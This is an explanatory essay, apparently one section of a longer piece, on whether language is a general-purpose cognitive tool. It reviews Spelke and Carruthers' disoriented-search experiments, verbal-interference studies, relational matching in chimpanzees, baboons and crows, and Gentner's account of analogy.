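# Language as a General-Purpose Cognitive Tool: Does It Explain Open-Ended Human Problem-Solving?

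## What is the claim that language explains human problem-solving?

Human beings prove theorems, play chess, draft legal codes and design aircraft. Natural selection cannot have favoured these skills directly, because nobody practised them while the human brain was evolving. One explanation for them is that language is a general-purpose cognitive tool. On this view, people who acquire words and grammar, and later logic, mathematics and writing, can work on almost any subject, including subjects for which they have no inborn ability. The philosopher Dennett (1994) gave a classic statement of the idea in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, treating words as "mind-tools" that make their users more intelligent, much as scissors make their users better at cutting. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) disagree, arguing in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*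 that language carries thoughts between people while other parts of the mind do the thinking.

### The puzzle

In 1870, Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, argued that foragers have better brains than they need. He thought a brain slightly larger than a gorilla's would have been enough for their way of life, yet theirs were very little inferior to a philosopher's. Because he believed natural selection could fit an organ only to its owner's needs, he concluded that a higher intelligence had steered human development. Few scientists accept that answer today, but in *The cognitive niche*, the psychologist Pinker (2010) thinks Wallace raised a good question: why can people do science, mathematics, philosophy and law, when life as a forager gave no opportunity to use such talents and no reward for having them?

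Pinker points out that people do not readily take to modern mathematics and science, which removes part of the puzzle. In most times and places, arithmetic has consisted of "one", "two" and "many", plus an ability to estimate larger amounts, and people's untaught intuitions about physics resemble the medieval theory of impetus more than Newton's mechanics. A good explanation should therefore not predict that calculus comes naturally. It has to account for the narrower but still strange fact that a few people invented the components of modern knowledge and everyone else can learn them.

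The claim also has to separate human problem-solving from animal feats that look similar. Beavers and people both build dams that take months to complete, but Dennett argues that very different processes produce them. His favourite evidence is an experiment by the ethologist L. Wilsson, who played recordings of running water to beavers through loudspeakers. The beavers plastered the loudspeakers with mud, whereas a person who wanted to stop the sound would have looked for the switch. Beavers' dam-building apparently rests on fixed routines, which work well as long as the sound of running water means a leak.

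### Open-endedness, skill and intelligence

The claim is meant to explain open-endedness, the capacity to take on kinds of problems that neither evolution nor earlier training prepared the solver for, with no evident limit on their variety. Research on culture has moved towards the same idea. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) compared human and animal cultures and concluded that faithful copying and gradual accumulation occur in other species too. They identified the open-ended scope of human culture as the neglected difference. According to The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?*, animal cultures affect a few crucial behaviours, such as courtship and feeding, whereas human cultures include clothing, table manners, storytelling and an ever-growing list of other activities.

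The phrase "no evident limit" is deliberately cautious, because it leaves open whether some topics are beyond human understanding. Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn have argued that the human mind, like that of any other species, must be closed to some topics, just as a spider cannot contemplate fishing. Dennett replies that this comparison leaves out language, which lets each human brain draw on the work of millions of others.

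Open-ended problem-solving differs from high skill in one domain. A chess program can beat every human champion and be unable to do anything else. Someone who plays chess badly, balances a chequebook and books flights online is far more open-ended than the program. Samuels (2026) gives these three activities as examples in *Modularity* and observes that nobody would posit a separate mental faculty for each. People assemble such capacities out of more basic ones, and the question is what enables them to do so.

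Open-endedness is also distinct from the g factor, the "general intelligence" of IQ research. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g is a statistical summary of those correlations. Some psychologists believe that g measures a real general ability. Kovacs and Conway (2019) think it is an index like socioeconomic status, which summarizes things like income but doesn't cause them. In their theory, the correlations arise because many tests draw on overlapping processes of attention and control, which limit performance whatever the subject matter.

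g describes differences between people. If everyone had exactly the same abilities, there would be no correlations and therefore no g, but everyone could still learn chess. g also doesn't reliably describe how a single mind is organised. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* reports a study of 101 young adults who did nine tasks on 100 occasions over six months. The pattern within individuals varied from person to person and differed greatly from the pattern between people.

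Fluid intelligence is closer to open-ended problem-solving. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) describes it as the capacity to reason and solve novel problems independently of previously acquired knowledge. But the usual tests measure how well someone handles a few puzzle formats, while open-endedness concerns how many kinds of problem a solver can take on at all.

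### A mind made of parts

The puzzle is hardest for those who think the mind consists largely of modules. A module is a part of a mind or machine specialised for one kind of information or task. In Fodor's influential account, which Samuels sets out, a typical module accepts only a narrow range of inputs, such as faces or the sounds of speech, which makes it domain-specific. It is also encapsulated, meaning that while working it cannot use most of the information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor applied the term mainly to perceptual systems and attributed reasoning to central systems that work differently. Evolutionary psychologists proposed that the mind is mostly or entirely modules, though they loosened the definition to "a system with a particular evolved function".

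A mind made up only of specialized systems should handle the problems those systems evolved for and do poorly on others. This account seems to be missing something domain-general, meaning usable on many unrelated kinds of problem. Language is an obvious candidate because it has no fixed subject matter, and the same grammar works for recipes, gossip and quantum mechanics.

Language gets this range from compositionality, which means that speakers build the meaning of a complex expression from the meanings of its parts and the way they are combined. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" use the same words but differ in meaning, and a listener can understand the second without ever having heard it. If a speaker has about ten choices for each word, there are 10ⁿ possible sentences of *n* words. Twenty words therefore allow 10²⁰ distinct sentences, which is Pinker's low estimate of how many a typical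 English speaker can produce or understand.

The compositionality of language explains how people can express endlessly many thoughts, but not where those thoughts come from. As Fedorenko and colleagues note, language may be compositional because thought already was.

### Three things called "language"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three things.

Public language is the shared stock of words, sentences and texts that people learn from one another. It gives people knowledge. Lupyan and Bergen (2015) note that a trainer has to shape a monkey's behaviour bit by bit to teach it to gather coconuts, whereas a person can be told the goal in seconds. Public language also supplies concepts. The central idea of *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) is that a vocabulary holds thousands of abstractions that earlier generations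 worked out. Very few people could invent number words, but children learn them along with the rest of the language.

Inner speech is talking to oneself silently, in full sentences or, as an article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes, in a compressed shorthand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* treats it as an open question whether this activity is speech, thought, both or neither. Dennett suggests that self-reminders and self-exhortations keep long trains of thought from wandering. He asks the reader to imagine a man climbing a rope with a plastic dustbin over his head. The scene is easy to imagine on a verbal cue, and he wonders whether a chimpanzee could put it together in its mind without one. He acknowledges that he offers no experiment. *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space* quotes Chomsky's guess that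 "probably 99.9%" of language use is internal to the mind. Even if the guess were accurate, it would not show that people think by means of inner speech, which might only be a running commentary on their thinking.

The third thing is the mental system that builds and interprets sentences. Neuroscientists locate it in the language network, a set of connected brain areas, mostly on the left side, that respond to words and sentence structure in speech, writing and sign. These areas respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of unconnected words, and more strongly to real words than to invented ones, which is the evidence that they process both grammar and meaning. They are distinct from the multiple demand network, which becomes active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including unfamiliar puzzles, arithmetic and logic. Fedorenko and colleagues base much of their argument on this separation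 and on reports that some adults with severe aphasia, the loss of language ability through brain damage, still reason well.

We may learn little about public language or inner speech from a finding about the ability to build sentences, and the same is true for findings about the other two. Someone who loses the ability to build sentences at fifty has already had decades of public language. Similarly, people who rarely talk silently to themselves may have learned much of what they know from books.

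Algebra, predicate logic and program code are formal languages, which are artificial notations with exact rules, unlike natural languages such as English or Nicaraguan Sign Language. Arkoudas and Batzoglou use "language" broadly, for any system with discrete symbols, rules for combining them and a systematic link between form and meaning, so mathematics counts as language by definition. Fedorenko and colleagues use the word narrowly. They count "nine" as linguistic, but "9" as a symbol that need not involve the language network. Writers who agree on every fact may therefore still disagree about whether algebra is an example of language or of thought without language.

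Formal languages count here as public language, because people inherit them and usually learn them through explanations in ordinary words. People can also rehearse them silently, as in mental arithmetic. So far, brain evidence suggests that formal languages do not use the sentence-building machinery. Writing records natural or formal language, and reading a sentence engages the language network much as hearing it does. Writing mainly helps by making the public store durable and taking over some of the work of inner speech, since a reasoner can put a step on paper and come back to it. Dennett says that language in general produces objects that people can review in any order and at any pace, but this description fits writing best.

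### Four ways in which versions of the claim differ

Fedorenko and colleagues sort the existing proposals along four dimensions.

Versions of the claim differ in scope, meaning which kinds of thinking language is supposed to affect. The broadest covers all propositional thought, which is any thought that can be true or false. More modest versions cover only particular kinds of thinking, such as exact arithmetic or combining knowledge from separate domains.

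Versions of the claim also differ on how important language is. Language may be necessary, so that the thinking cannot happen without it, or it may only help, making the thinking faster or more accurate. This distinction is not always sharp. If a proof would take a thousand years without notation and an afternoon with it, notation only speeds up the work in principle, but a mathematician needs it in practice.

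Proposals also differ in which features of language they use to explain problem-solving. Some cite the words and sentence structure that all natural languages share, while others cite features of particular languages, such as a word for a certain concept. An explanation of open-endedness must rely mostly on the shared features, since the capacity is not confined to speakers of a few languages. Particular vocabularies could still explain why some communities became able to solve certain problems earlier than others.

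Finally, the claim can vary in when language is needed. Language might be needed only while a child's abilities develop, or adults might also need it each time they think. Dennett compares adult thought without language to barefoot waterskiing, which people can do only for short periods and only after preparing with skis.

The table gives five versions, roughly from strongest to weakest, with an observation that would count decisively against each.

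| Version | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | All propositional thought requires language, at every age | An infant, an animal or an adult without language reasons from one belief to another |
| Limited necessity | Adults need language for one named kind of thinking | Adults with severe aphasia succeed at that kind of thinking |
| Developmental | Children need language to acquire an ability, which may later run without it | People who grew up without a conventional language acquire the ability anyway |
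| Inherited concepts | Learners owe much of their generality to the abstractions in public language | Learners with rich experience but no language reach the same range of abilities |
| Facilitation | Language makes adults faster or more accurate at a task | Occupying people's language ability, for instance by having them repeat speech, harms the task no more than an equally demanding distraction |

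The universal version is the easiest to refute. The limited versions are safer, but only because when one task counts against them, their defenders can move to another that nobody has tried. Fedorenko and colleagues therefore ask defenders to name the kind of thinking they mean, and ideally the experiment, in advance. The developmental version is hard to test cleanly because even homesigners, deaf people who grew up without a conventional language and use self-made gestures, live among people who count, trade and use tools that language helped to create.

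The facilitation version could be true of many tasks without explaining open-endedness, because doing familiar tasks a little faster differs from taking up new ones. The middle three versions bear most directly on the puzzle, and on these the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Lupyan and colleagues argue that learning a language equips the mind with abstractions, which then shape thinking that may itself be non-linguistic; they do not claim that people think in sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues accept that language transformed the species by passing knowledge between generations. The two camps still disagree about whether language only delivers knowledge to a mind that could already think in every relevant way, or whether learning it makes new kinds of thinking possible.

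Language models provide a new kind of evidence in that dispute. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Training adjusts these values to reduce the error in the model's predictions of what comes next in a passage of text. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Lupyan and colleagues ask whether it is a coincidence that such wide-ranging abilities came from training on natural language. They predict that networks trained only on non-linguistic data would struggle with analogy, sophisticated reasoning about other minds, and learning a wide set of skills unrelated to survival.

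### The rival explanations

Several other accounts try to explain the same capacity. One posits a language of thought, an inner system of symbols in which people think and which need not be any natural language. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) develops a version with many such systems, each resembling a small programming language for one subject, that exchange information through interfaces. Another account is cumulative culture, the build-up of knowledge and technique over generations beyond what any individual could invent. Pinker favours metaphorical abstraction, in which people take mental abilities that evolved for reasoning about space, force and social life, apply them to abstract subjects and combine them. Finally, humans may just have more of what other animals have, such as working memory and control of attention, and this difference in amount may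 be enough to explain the capacity.

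## Does language join kinds of knowledge that would otherwise stay apart?

People often have thoughts that no single module could produce. *In defense of language-independent flexibility* (Duval, 2024) gives the example of thinking that the smallest object in a room is the most expensive one. The modules for size and value each lack the other's information, so something must combine their outputs. In the early 2000s, the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that natural language does this. They claimed that language is necessary, but limited the claim to thinking that crosses domains. The proposal came with an experiment in which a disoriented person looks for a hidden object in a rectangular room.

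### Core knowledge and what sentences add

Spelke calls the abilities that infants start with "core knowledge". Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, describe four domain-specific core systems, for objects, agents (people and animals that act on their own), number and geometry, and suggest a possible fifth for social partners. Their evidence comes from human infants, other primates, and children and adults in diverse cultures.

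Other animals have similar core knowledge systems, so core knowledge alone can't explain why only humans do science. Spelke argued in her 2003 essay *What makes us smart?* that language makes the difference. According to Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Katsnelson (1999), in *Sources of Flexibility in Human Cognition*, any natural language would be enough. Every natural language has words from different domains, such as "left", "red" and "truck", and a grammar that lets speakers combine them regardless of domain. The phrase "left of the red truck" combines geometry, colour and knowledge of objects.

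Fodor argued that language could not extend thought in this way, because a child can learn an expression only by matching it to a thought the child can already have. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues reply that the child only has to match the individual words. A child can learn "left" using the system for geometry and "blue" using the system for colour, even if the two systems never exchange information. Grammar then lets the child combine the words into a phrase whose meaning neither system could represent.

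### Carruthers's mechanism

Carruthers worked out how this might happen in an adult. Suppose someone has watched an experimenter hide a toy in a corner. The person's geometry module produces the thought that the toy is in a corner with a long wall to its left and a short wall to its right. Another module, which deals with the properties of objects, produces the thought that the toy is by the blue wall. Both thoughts go to the part of the language system that produces speech, which is already connected to the modules because people need to be able to talk about the output of each one.

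The speech system turns the two thoughts into two sentences. Both refer to the same toy and the same wall, and grammar allows another adjective before "wall", so the system can merge them into "The toy is in the corner with a long wall to its left and a short blue wall to its right." Carruthers holds that in these cases the merged sentence is itself the thought. The speaker does not first have a complete thought and then find words for it, as on the usual view of speech. By "sentence" he means its words and grammatical structure, which linguists call its logical form. People can think with this structure unconsciously, or add imagined sounds to it and experience it as inner speech.

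The parts of the mind that understand speech then process the imagined sentence as if someone else had said it. But a module that accepts only geometry can't use a sentence about colour. Carruthers suggests that people convert the sentence into a mental model, a picture-like representation of the situation it describes. Modules evolved to work on what people perceive, so each can take from the model whatever belongs to its domain. The modules' new outputs can go into another sentence, which starts the cycle again. People can also start a search in several modules at once by silently asking themselves a question.

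In *Modularity, language, and the flexibility of thought*, Carruthers replied to critics by limiting the claim to some human thought processes and some of the distinctive flexibility of human thinking. The main alternative, which Pinker favours, is that modules connect to one another directly, without language. To decide between these views, researchers needed to find two modules whose outputs people could combine only with the help of language.

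### The room with one blue wall

Suppose a person sees keys being hidden in a corner of a plain white rectangular room, then turns around with eyes closed until disoriented. The person now has only the room itself to go by. They remember that the corner had a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, but the diagonally opposite corner does too, so shape narrows the four corners to two. If one of the short walls is blue, remembering that the keys were by the blue wall also leaves two corners, one at each end of it. To identify a single corner, the person must combine shape and colour and remember that the keys were at the left end of the blue wall. A person who guesses will be right 25% of the time, a person who uses only shape will be right 50% of the time, and a person who combines shape and colour will always be right.

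Ken Cheng introduced this kind of task in 1986, with rats. He let each rat find food in a rectangular chamber, took the rat out, disoriented it and put it back. The walls differed in brightness and the corners had distinctive patterns and smells, yet the rats searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally often. Rats do use such features in other tasks. Cheng concluded that they find their bearings with an encapsulated "geometric module", which uses only the shape of their surroundings. This would usually serve a wild animal well, since natural landscapes are seldom symmetrical and their shape lasts longer than snow, plants or scent marks.

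Hermer and Spelke (1996) found the same pattern in children aged 18 to 24 months. A parent covered the child's eyes and slowly turned the child around. Even when one wall was bright blue, the children went to the diagonally opposite corner as often as to the correct one, whereas adults went to the correct corner.

Children start to succeed at about six, when many also begin to use "left" and "right". In a further study of children aged five to seven, Hermer-Vazquez found that those who produced phrases such as "left of the orange one" were better at finding the object. Success was unrelated to age, non-verbal IQ, vocabulary size or how well the children understood spatial language. These correlations fit Spelke's account, but the two abilities could also have a common cause, such as the child's spatial knowledge becoming easier to access.

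### Occupying adults' language

Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues used verbal interference to look for stronger evidence. They asked 16 students to repeat recorded newspaper articles aloud, word by word, while an experimenter hid a ring of keys in a room measuring 1.92 by 1.23 metres. The students turned at least ten times with their eyes closed, then pointed to where they thought the keys were. When they were not repeating speech, they mostly chose the correct corner. When they were, they behaved like the rats and toddlers: they still used the room's shape, but their use of the blue wall fell to chance.

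Repeating speech might simply be tiring or distracting, so the researchers gave another 16 students a task without language, clapping along with a recorded rhythm that changed every eight beats. These students were less accurate than when they had no second task, but they still chose the correct corner far more often than the opposite one. Repeating speech impaired performance significantly more. To check that clapping was not just easier, the researchers had 15 other students repeat speech or a rhythm while searching a screen for a letter L among Ts. The rhythm tasks were at least as disruptive as repeating speech. But each group had only five students, so the test could easily have missed a difference in difficulty. It also measured demands on visual attention, not spatial memory.

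Two more experiments tested whether the students had simply overlooked the wall. In one, an experimenter hid a sticker directly behind the blue or the white short wall, then moved both walls out of the room. Students repeating speech still chose the correct wall about 92% of the time, so they could remember its colour. In the other, the object was in a corner to the left or right of one of the movable walls. Students repeating speech tended to choose the correct side, but they were as likely to choose it at the wrong wall as at the correct one. The researchers estimated that the separate losses in memory for shape and colour would have reduced accuracy by only about 10%, much less than the drop they found. This is good evidence that the students had trouble using the two facts together, but it doesn't establish that they needed a sentence to do so.

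### Other ways to cause the same failure

Later experiments found that repeating speech had a smaller effect, which depended on the instructions. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues had told students only that they would "see something happening" that they should try to notice. Ratliff and Newcombe (2005), in *Human Spatial Reorientation using Dual Task Paradigms*, repeated the first experiment with 19 students and the same vague instructions. They told another 19 exactly what the task was and gave them a practice trial. They also gave 16 students a spatial task instead of the speech. These students pictured a block letter and went around its corners, saying "yes" or "no" to indicate whether each corner was, for instance, at the very top or bottom.

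The table gives the average number of correct searches out of four in the room with the blue wall. Guessing would give one, and using only the room's shape would give two.

| Instructions and second task | Without second task | With second task |
|---|---|---|
| Vague instructions, repeating speech | 3.32 | 2.68 |
| Clear instructions and practice, repeating speech | 3.74 | 3.48 |
| Vague instructions, picturing letters | 3.56 | 2.06 |

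With vague instructions, repeating speech lowered accuracy, but students still used the blue wall more often than chance would predict. With clear instructions, the remaining drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. The hiding place changed between trials, so students had to combine side and colour afresh while repeating speech. This would be true even if the practice trial had let them work out a verbal strategy in advance, as a defender of Spelke's view might suggest.

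The spatial task impaired performance the most, reducing it to the level students reached in the all-white room. The task involved some language, since students had to remember a verbal instruction and answer aloud, but saying "yes" and "no" requires much less grammar than repeating a newspaper article. The results suggest that both tasks compete for some general or spatial resource. In *Spatial reorientation*, Hupbach, Hardt and colleagues also found spatial interference more disruptive than verbal interference. In the later journal article *Is language necessary for human spatial reorientation?* (2008), Ratliff and Newcombe reported that neither task prevented adults from using the wall in a larger room.

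Poor instructions can't fully explain the 1999 results. In one of those experiments, the researcher tapped on the blue and white walls until each student had clearly looked at them, and students who were repeating speech still failed. But looking at a wall is different from realising that its colour will help. In *Dual-Task Interference in Spatial Reorientation*, repeating meaningful prose disrupted adults only when the instructions were unclear and irrelevant things to look at also distracted them. Repeating nonsense syllables had a similar effect. Nonsense syllables have no grammar, so this result counts against Carruthers's idea that the sentence-building system does the combining. However, repeating them could still keep a person from silently rehearsing a phrase.

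### Fish, chicks and larger rooms

Language is not the only way to combine shape with colour, since Ratliff and Newcombe list several animal species that can do it. Disoriented fish can use a landmark together with the shape of their tank to find the exit, and chicks, pigeons and rhesus monkeys can find a goal in similar tasks.

Defenders of the language account have two replies. Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that animals usually get extensive training, whereas human adults succeed almost at once. Cheng's own rats improved after many trials, but when he removed the patterned panels from the correct corner and the opposite one, they went back to choosing equally between the two. They had apparently learned to look for a particular pattern but not how it related to the rest of the room. Carruthers added that an animal could use the two kinds of information one after the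 other. It could go to the blue wall first and then choose the end that matches the remembered shape, without having the single thought "left of the blue wall".

These replies weaken the case for combined thoughts in human adults as well as in fish and chicks. If finding blue and then turning left is enough to solve the task, people could solve it that way too. Success can therefore show that someone uses both kinds of information, but not that they form one thought containing both.

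The effect of room size is a further problem for the language account. Learmonth, Newcombe and Huttenlocher reported in 2001 that children between 17 and 24 months used the landmark as well as the shape when the room had four times the floor area of Hermer and Spelke's. Carruthers suggested that walking across a larger room gives children more time to think, which might help those who can only just produce the necessary phrase. That could explain some of the later results with four- to six-year-olds, but toddlers won't be able to say "left of the blue wall" for years. A more plausible explanation is that landmarks are more useful in large spaces. Shusterman, Lee and Spelke (2011) note that adults also rely more on landmarks, and less on geometry, in larger rooms.

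Philosophers had already questioned whether the experiments supported Carruthers. Samuels (2002) argued that they provide no reason at all to accept his thesis, and Rice (2011) argued in *Massive Modularity, Content Integration, and Language* that people combine information outside the language system. Both suggested that a non-linguistic system might combine the information, but Duval thinks they described it too vaguely to test and proposes place cells as a specific candidate. These cells are in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and each one fires when an animal is in a particular spot.

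After experimenters disorient a rodent, its place cells usually realign with the shape of the enclosure. They can also realign with a coloured card on the wall if the animal, while still oriented, had seen the card stay in one place. An animal 15 centimetres from the card could be anywhere on a rough half-circle around it, so the card alone does not determine its location. Duval infers that the place-cell system combines the card with the geometry. Rodents have no language, so the combining must happen without it.

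Duval suggests that rats so often go to the wrong corner because psychologists usually disorient them before every visit, so the rats never learn that the coloured wall is a stable landmark. If so, rats that have explored such a room without being disoriented, and without finding any food, should later choose the correct corner more often than rats new to the room. Duval knows of no published experiment that tests this prediction.

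Duval's argument assumes that animals have separate systems for shape and landmarks, which some researchers deny. It also concerns two sources of information about one subject, the animal's location, so it does not show that a rat could combine, for example, knowledge of tools with knowledge of other rats. The original experiments have the same limitation. Even if language were necessary for combining the shape of a room with the colour of its walls, concluding that language connects every part of the mind would be a large further step.

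### Needed, faster or better directed?

Carruthers himself had rejected the argument by 2012. According to Duval, he now explains the results by supposing that adults notice that a sentence such as "It is left of the red wall" contains everything they need, repeat it to themselves, and later follow it much like an instruction. Young children who don't know the word "left" may try "It is near the red wall", but they see that this leaves out the side and don't rehearse it. Repeating speech aloud would interfere with rehearsal, so people would fall back on the shape of the room. On this account, a sentence is a useful reminder, and the mind may have other ways of combining the same information.

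Evidence from aphasia supports this more modest role. Bek and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with aphasia still used the landmark to find their bearings. If adults had to build a sentence each time they combined shape and colour, people with aphasia should have been able to use only shape.

Shusterman and colleagues give the clearest indication of how language helps. They tested four-year-olds in a small rectangular room with one red wall. The children used the wall much more when the experimenter said she was hiding a sticker at the red wall. They also improved when she said only that the red wall could help them get the sticker, which didn't indicate where it was. Calling the wall pretty didn't have this effect. The helpful remarks didn't contain the combination "left of the red wall", so the children must have learned from them that the wall mattered and supplied the side themselves.

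Of the three roles language might have in this task, directing attention to what is relevant therefore has the best support. For adults, rehearsing a phrase probably also helps them remember. Adults do not seem to need language to combine the two kinds of information. It is harder to say whether language helps them do so faster, because these experiments mostly counted correct choices and did not time them.

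Language could still matter more during childhood. Hyde and colleagues (2010) tested a 13-year-old deaf child who had grown up without a full language. The child did very well on navigation tasks that required only geometry or only landmarks, and very poorly on similar tasks that required both. Spelke would predict this pattern, but it is a single case, and a child without a full language also misses much ordinary teaching and conversation. In her *Precis of What Babies Know*, Spelke suggests that learning a language may begin a uniquely human kind of learning that takes infants beyond core knowledge. Krøjgaard, Sonne and Kingo (2024), in *More than language is needed to represent and combine different core knowledge components*, doubt that language is the medium in which people combine that knowledge. The reorientation experiments give them good reason for doubt, but experiments in which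 adults repeat speech for a few minutes can't show what those adults could have done if they had never learned to talk.

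## Do words make new comparisons and concepts possible?

Spelke proposed that people use grammar to combine facts. Another view is that even a single word can extend thought, because having a name for something changes what people can compare it with. Researchers test this by studying children who are just learning the relevant words, animals trained with artificial symbols, and people who grew up with little language.

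### What a label could add

A label lets people group things that look different. Cherries and bricks have little in common, but someone with the word "red" can group them by colour and ignore their other features. Lupyan and colleagues think that much abstract reasoning depends on this ability to attend to a single dimension. One object can also have several labels, and Gentner (2003) observes in *Why We're So Smart* that people focus on different facts about a cat when they call it a pet, a carnivore or a lap warmer.

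Some labels name relations between things, such as being identical, being larger or eating one another. Psychologists use a matching task to test how well animals and children compare relations. The subject sees a sample pair, AA, and must choose between two other pairs, BB and CD. The correct choice is BB, because its two items are identical, like those in AA. If the sample were EF, the correct choice would be CD. The sample and the correct pair share no items, so the subject can't succeed by looking for an item it saw in the sample.

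The essay *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* explains why matching pairs by their relation, such as AA with BB, is harder than matching an apple to an apple. To check whether two As are alike, one can imagine laying one on top of the other. This doesn't work for AA and BB, which look nothing alike. But a subject who has labelled AA and BB "same" and CD "different" can compare the relations by matching their labels, which is about as easy as matching apples.

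### Chimpanzees with plastic words

The psychologist David Premack taught chimpanzees to use pieces of plastic as words. The chimpanzees learned to put the piece for "same" between two oranges and the piece for "different" between a banana and an apple, and most of them could then do this with new objects. According to the essay, untrained chimpanzees never match relations, but the trained ones succeeded on their first problem. They could also solve analogies such as "can opener is to can as key is to padlock", in which the tools look different and people move them differently, so only their purpose is the same.

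Premack (1983), in *The codes of man and beasts*, reported that the training improved the chimpanzees' abstract judgement but not their reasoning about where objects were or how to get them. This makes it unlikely that the animals had merely become more attentive or more used to being around experimenters.

Premack's animals had learned plastic words, so their success might have depended on something like a language. Thompson, Oden and Boysen (1997), in *Language-naive chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) judge relations between relations*, tested three chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens, including tokens for numbers, but had no language training. The researchers rewarded every choice, so the test could not teach the animals the answer. The three did as well at matching relations as Sarah, a chimpanzee with language training and practice at analogies. The researchers credited experience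 with tokens that were consistently paired with an abstract relation, rather than language itself. Christie and Gentner (2014) note that chimpanzees with symbol training have passed this kind of test in as few as 32 trials.

Tokens can also help by hiding something tempting. Gentner describes experiments by Sarah Boysen in which a chimpanzee pointed to one of two piles of sweets and received the other. Pointing to the smaller pile was therefore the best strategy, but the chimpanzees kept pointing to the larger one even after many trials. When Boysen replaced the sweets with numerals that the animals already knew, they chose the smaller number and got the larger reward. The numerals apparently made it easier to think about the amounts without reaching for the food, since they added no new information about quantity.

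None of this proves that the label caused the animals' success in the matching task. An animal that learns a token for "same" also spends a long time being rewarded for noticing sameness, and that practice alone might be enough. According to the essay, chimpanzees can learn to match relations without any words, by trial and error on a limited set of pairs, although this often takes hundreds of trials. Tokens also don't help every species, since macaques that had the same token training learned to match objects but not relations.

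The ability to notice sameness also comes before any label for it. After playing with a pair of identical toys, four 18-month-old chimpanzees spent longer with a pair of different toys than with a new identical pair. Human infants respond to the relation "same" by three months, according to *Representations of Abstract Relations in Infancy*, but children don't learn to apply the words "same" and "different" to pairs of things until their fourth year. Labels therefore don't create the concept of sameness. At most, they help an individual use it deliberately to choose between pairs.

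### Baboons and crows without them

Experiments with other animals have shown that relational matching doesn't require symbol training, as Gentner thought in 2003 that it did. Fagot and Thompson (2011), in *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons*, trained 29 baboons that had never used symbols. Six learned the task, and five of those could then do it with new shapes. They succeeded even when the wrong pair shared an item with the sample, so that matching by appearance would have misled them. According to the news report *Monkeys also reason through analogy* (2011), the training took several thousand trials, and after a break of nearly a year the baboons relearned the task much faster than they had first learned it. Truppa, Piano Mortari and colleagues (2011), in *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, reported the first success by a monkey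 from the Americas.

Two hooded crows did much better than the baboons, of which only six in 29 succeeded after thousands of trials, so relational matching without symbols may not be as hard as the baboons' results suggest. Smirnova, Zorina and colleagues (2015), in *Crows Spontaneously Exhibit Analogical Reasoning*, first taught the crows to match single pictures by colour, shape or number of items, then showed them pairs for the first time. In each session, the correct pair looked like the sample in some way in 36 trials, and only the relation matched in the other 12. In those 12, both cups held mealworms, so the crows got food whichever they chose.

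In their first sessions with pairs that varied in size, shape and colour, the crows averaged about 78% correct on the relational trials, where guessing would give 50%. They were just as accurate on trials they could solve by appearance. Accuracy did not change significantly over eight sessions, so the birds were not slowly learning the task during the test. One weakness is that the other 36 trials did reward correct choices, and a crow that matched relations would have been right on those too. The experiment also had only two birds. Still, neither had a symbol for "same", and Smirnova and colleagues concluded that extensive experience with sameness is enough without one. Their later review, *How do crows and parrots come to spontaneously perceive relations-between-relations?*, suggests that success may depend on what kind of matching an animal learned beforehand.

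The animal evidence therefore refutes the claim that only a creature with symbols can compare relations, but it leaves open the weaker claim that symbols make the ability much easier to learn. Chimpanzees with tokens needed far fewer trials than baboons without them, but these are different species with different training, and the crows did well without tokens. A fair test would give animals of one species equal practice with sameness and give tokens to only half of them.

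Sameness is also an unusually simple relation. A crow that has grasped it is still far from grasping concepts such as "predator", "alibi" or "interest rate". According to the essay on sameness, it is doubtful that any animal other than humans can match relations whose parts are themselves relations, which much of science requires. If language explains human open-endedness in this way, it must be because of the number and depth of the relations that people can name.

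### Gentner's account

Gentner argues that humans are intelligent because they are exceptionally good at analogy and have languages full of words for relations, and that each improves the other. Infants already compare things, but only things that are alike in almost every way. Comparing two similar cases makes their shared relations easier to notice, which then helps the child compare cases that look less alike. A shared word can start the process by prompting a child to compare things that never appear side by side.

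According to Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of analogy, people compare two situations by lining up their parts. Each part of one situation can correspond to only one part of the other. If two relations correspond, so must the things they relate. When several alignments are possible, people prefer the one that preserves the largest connected system of relations. They then use that alignment to draw conclusions about the less familiar situation.

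"The dog chased the cat" is easy to compare with "the coyote chased the lynx" because both the animals and the relation are similar. Comparing it with one company's takeover bid for another is harder because only the relation is similar. Comparing it with "the cat chased the mouse" is harder still, at least for children. They are tempted to match the two cats, even though one is chased and the other does the chasing.

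Words for relations are harder to learn than words for things. Four-year-olds may think that an uncle is a nice man with a pipe, or that an island is a place with sand and palm trees. In one experiment, Gentner and a colleague told children that a knife was "the blick" for a watermelon and an axe was "the blick" for a tree, then asked for the blick for a sheet of paper. Four- and six-year-olds chose scissors over a pencil or more paper, while three-year-olds guessed.

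Gentner's best evidence comes from an experiment with Mary Jo Rattermann. A three-year-old and an experimenter each had a row of three objects arranged by size. The child watched the experimenter hide a sticker under one of her objects, and could find another sticker under the object in the same position in the child's own row. To make this difficult, the researchers chose the objects so that the one in the child's row that looked the same as the experimenter's was in the wrong position. With simple objects, the children were right 54% of the time. With detailed, eye-catching objects, they were right 32% of the time, no better than guessing, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial.

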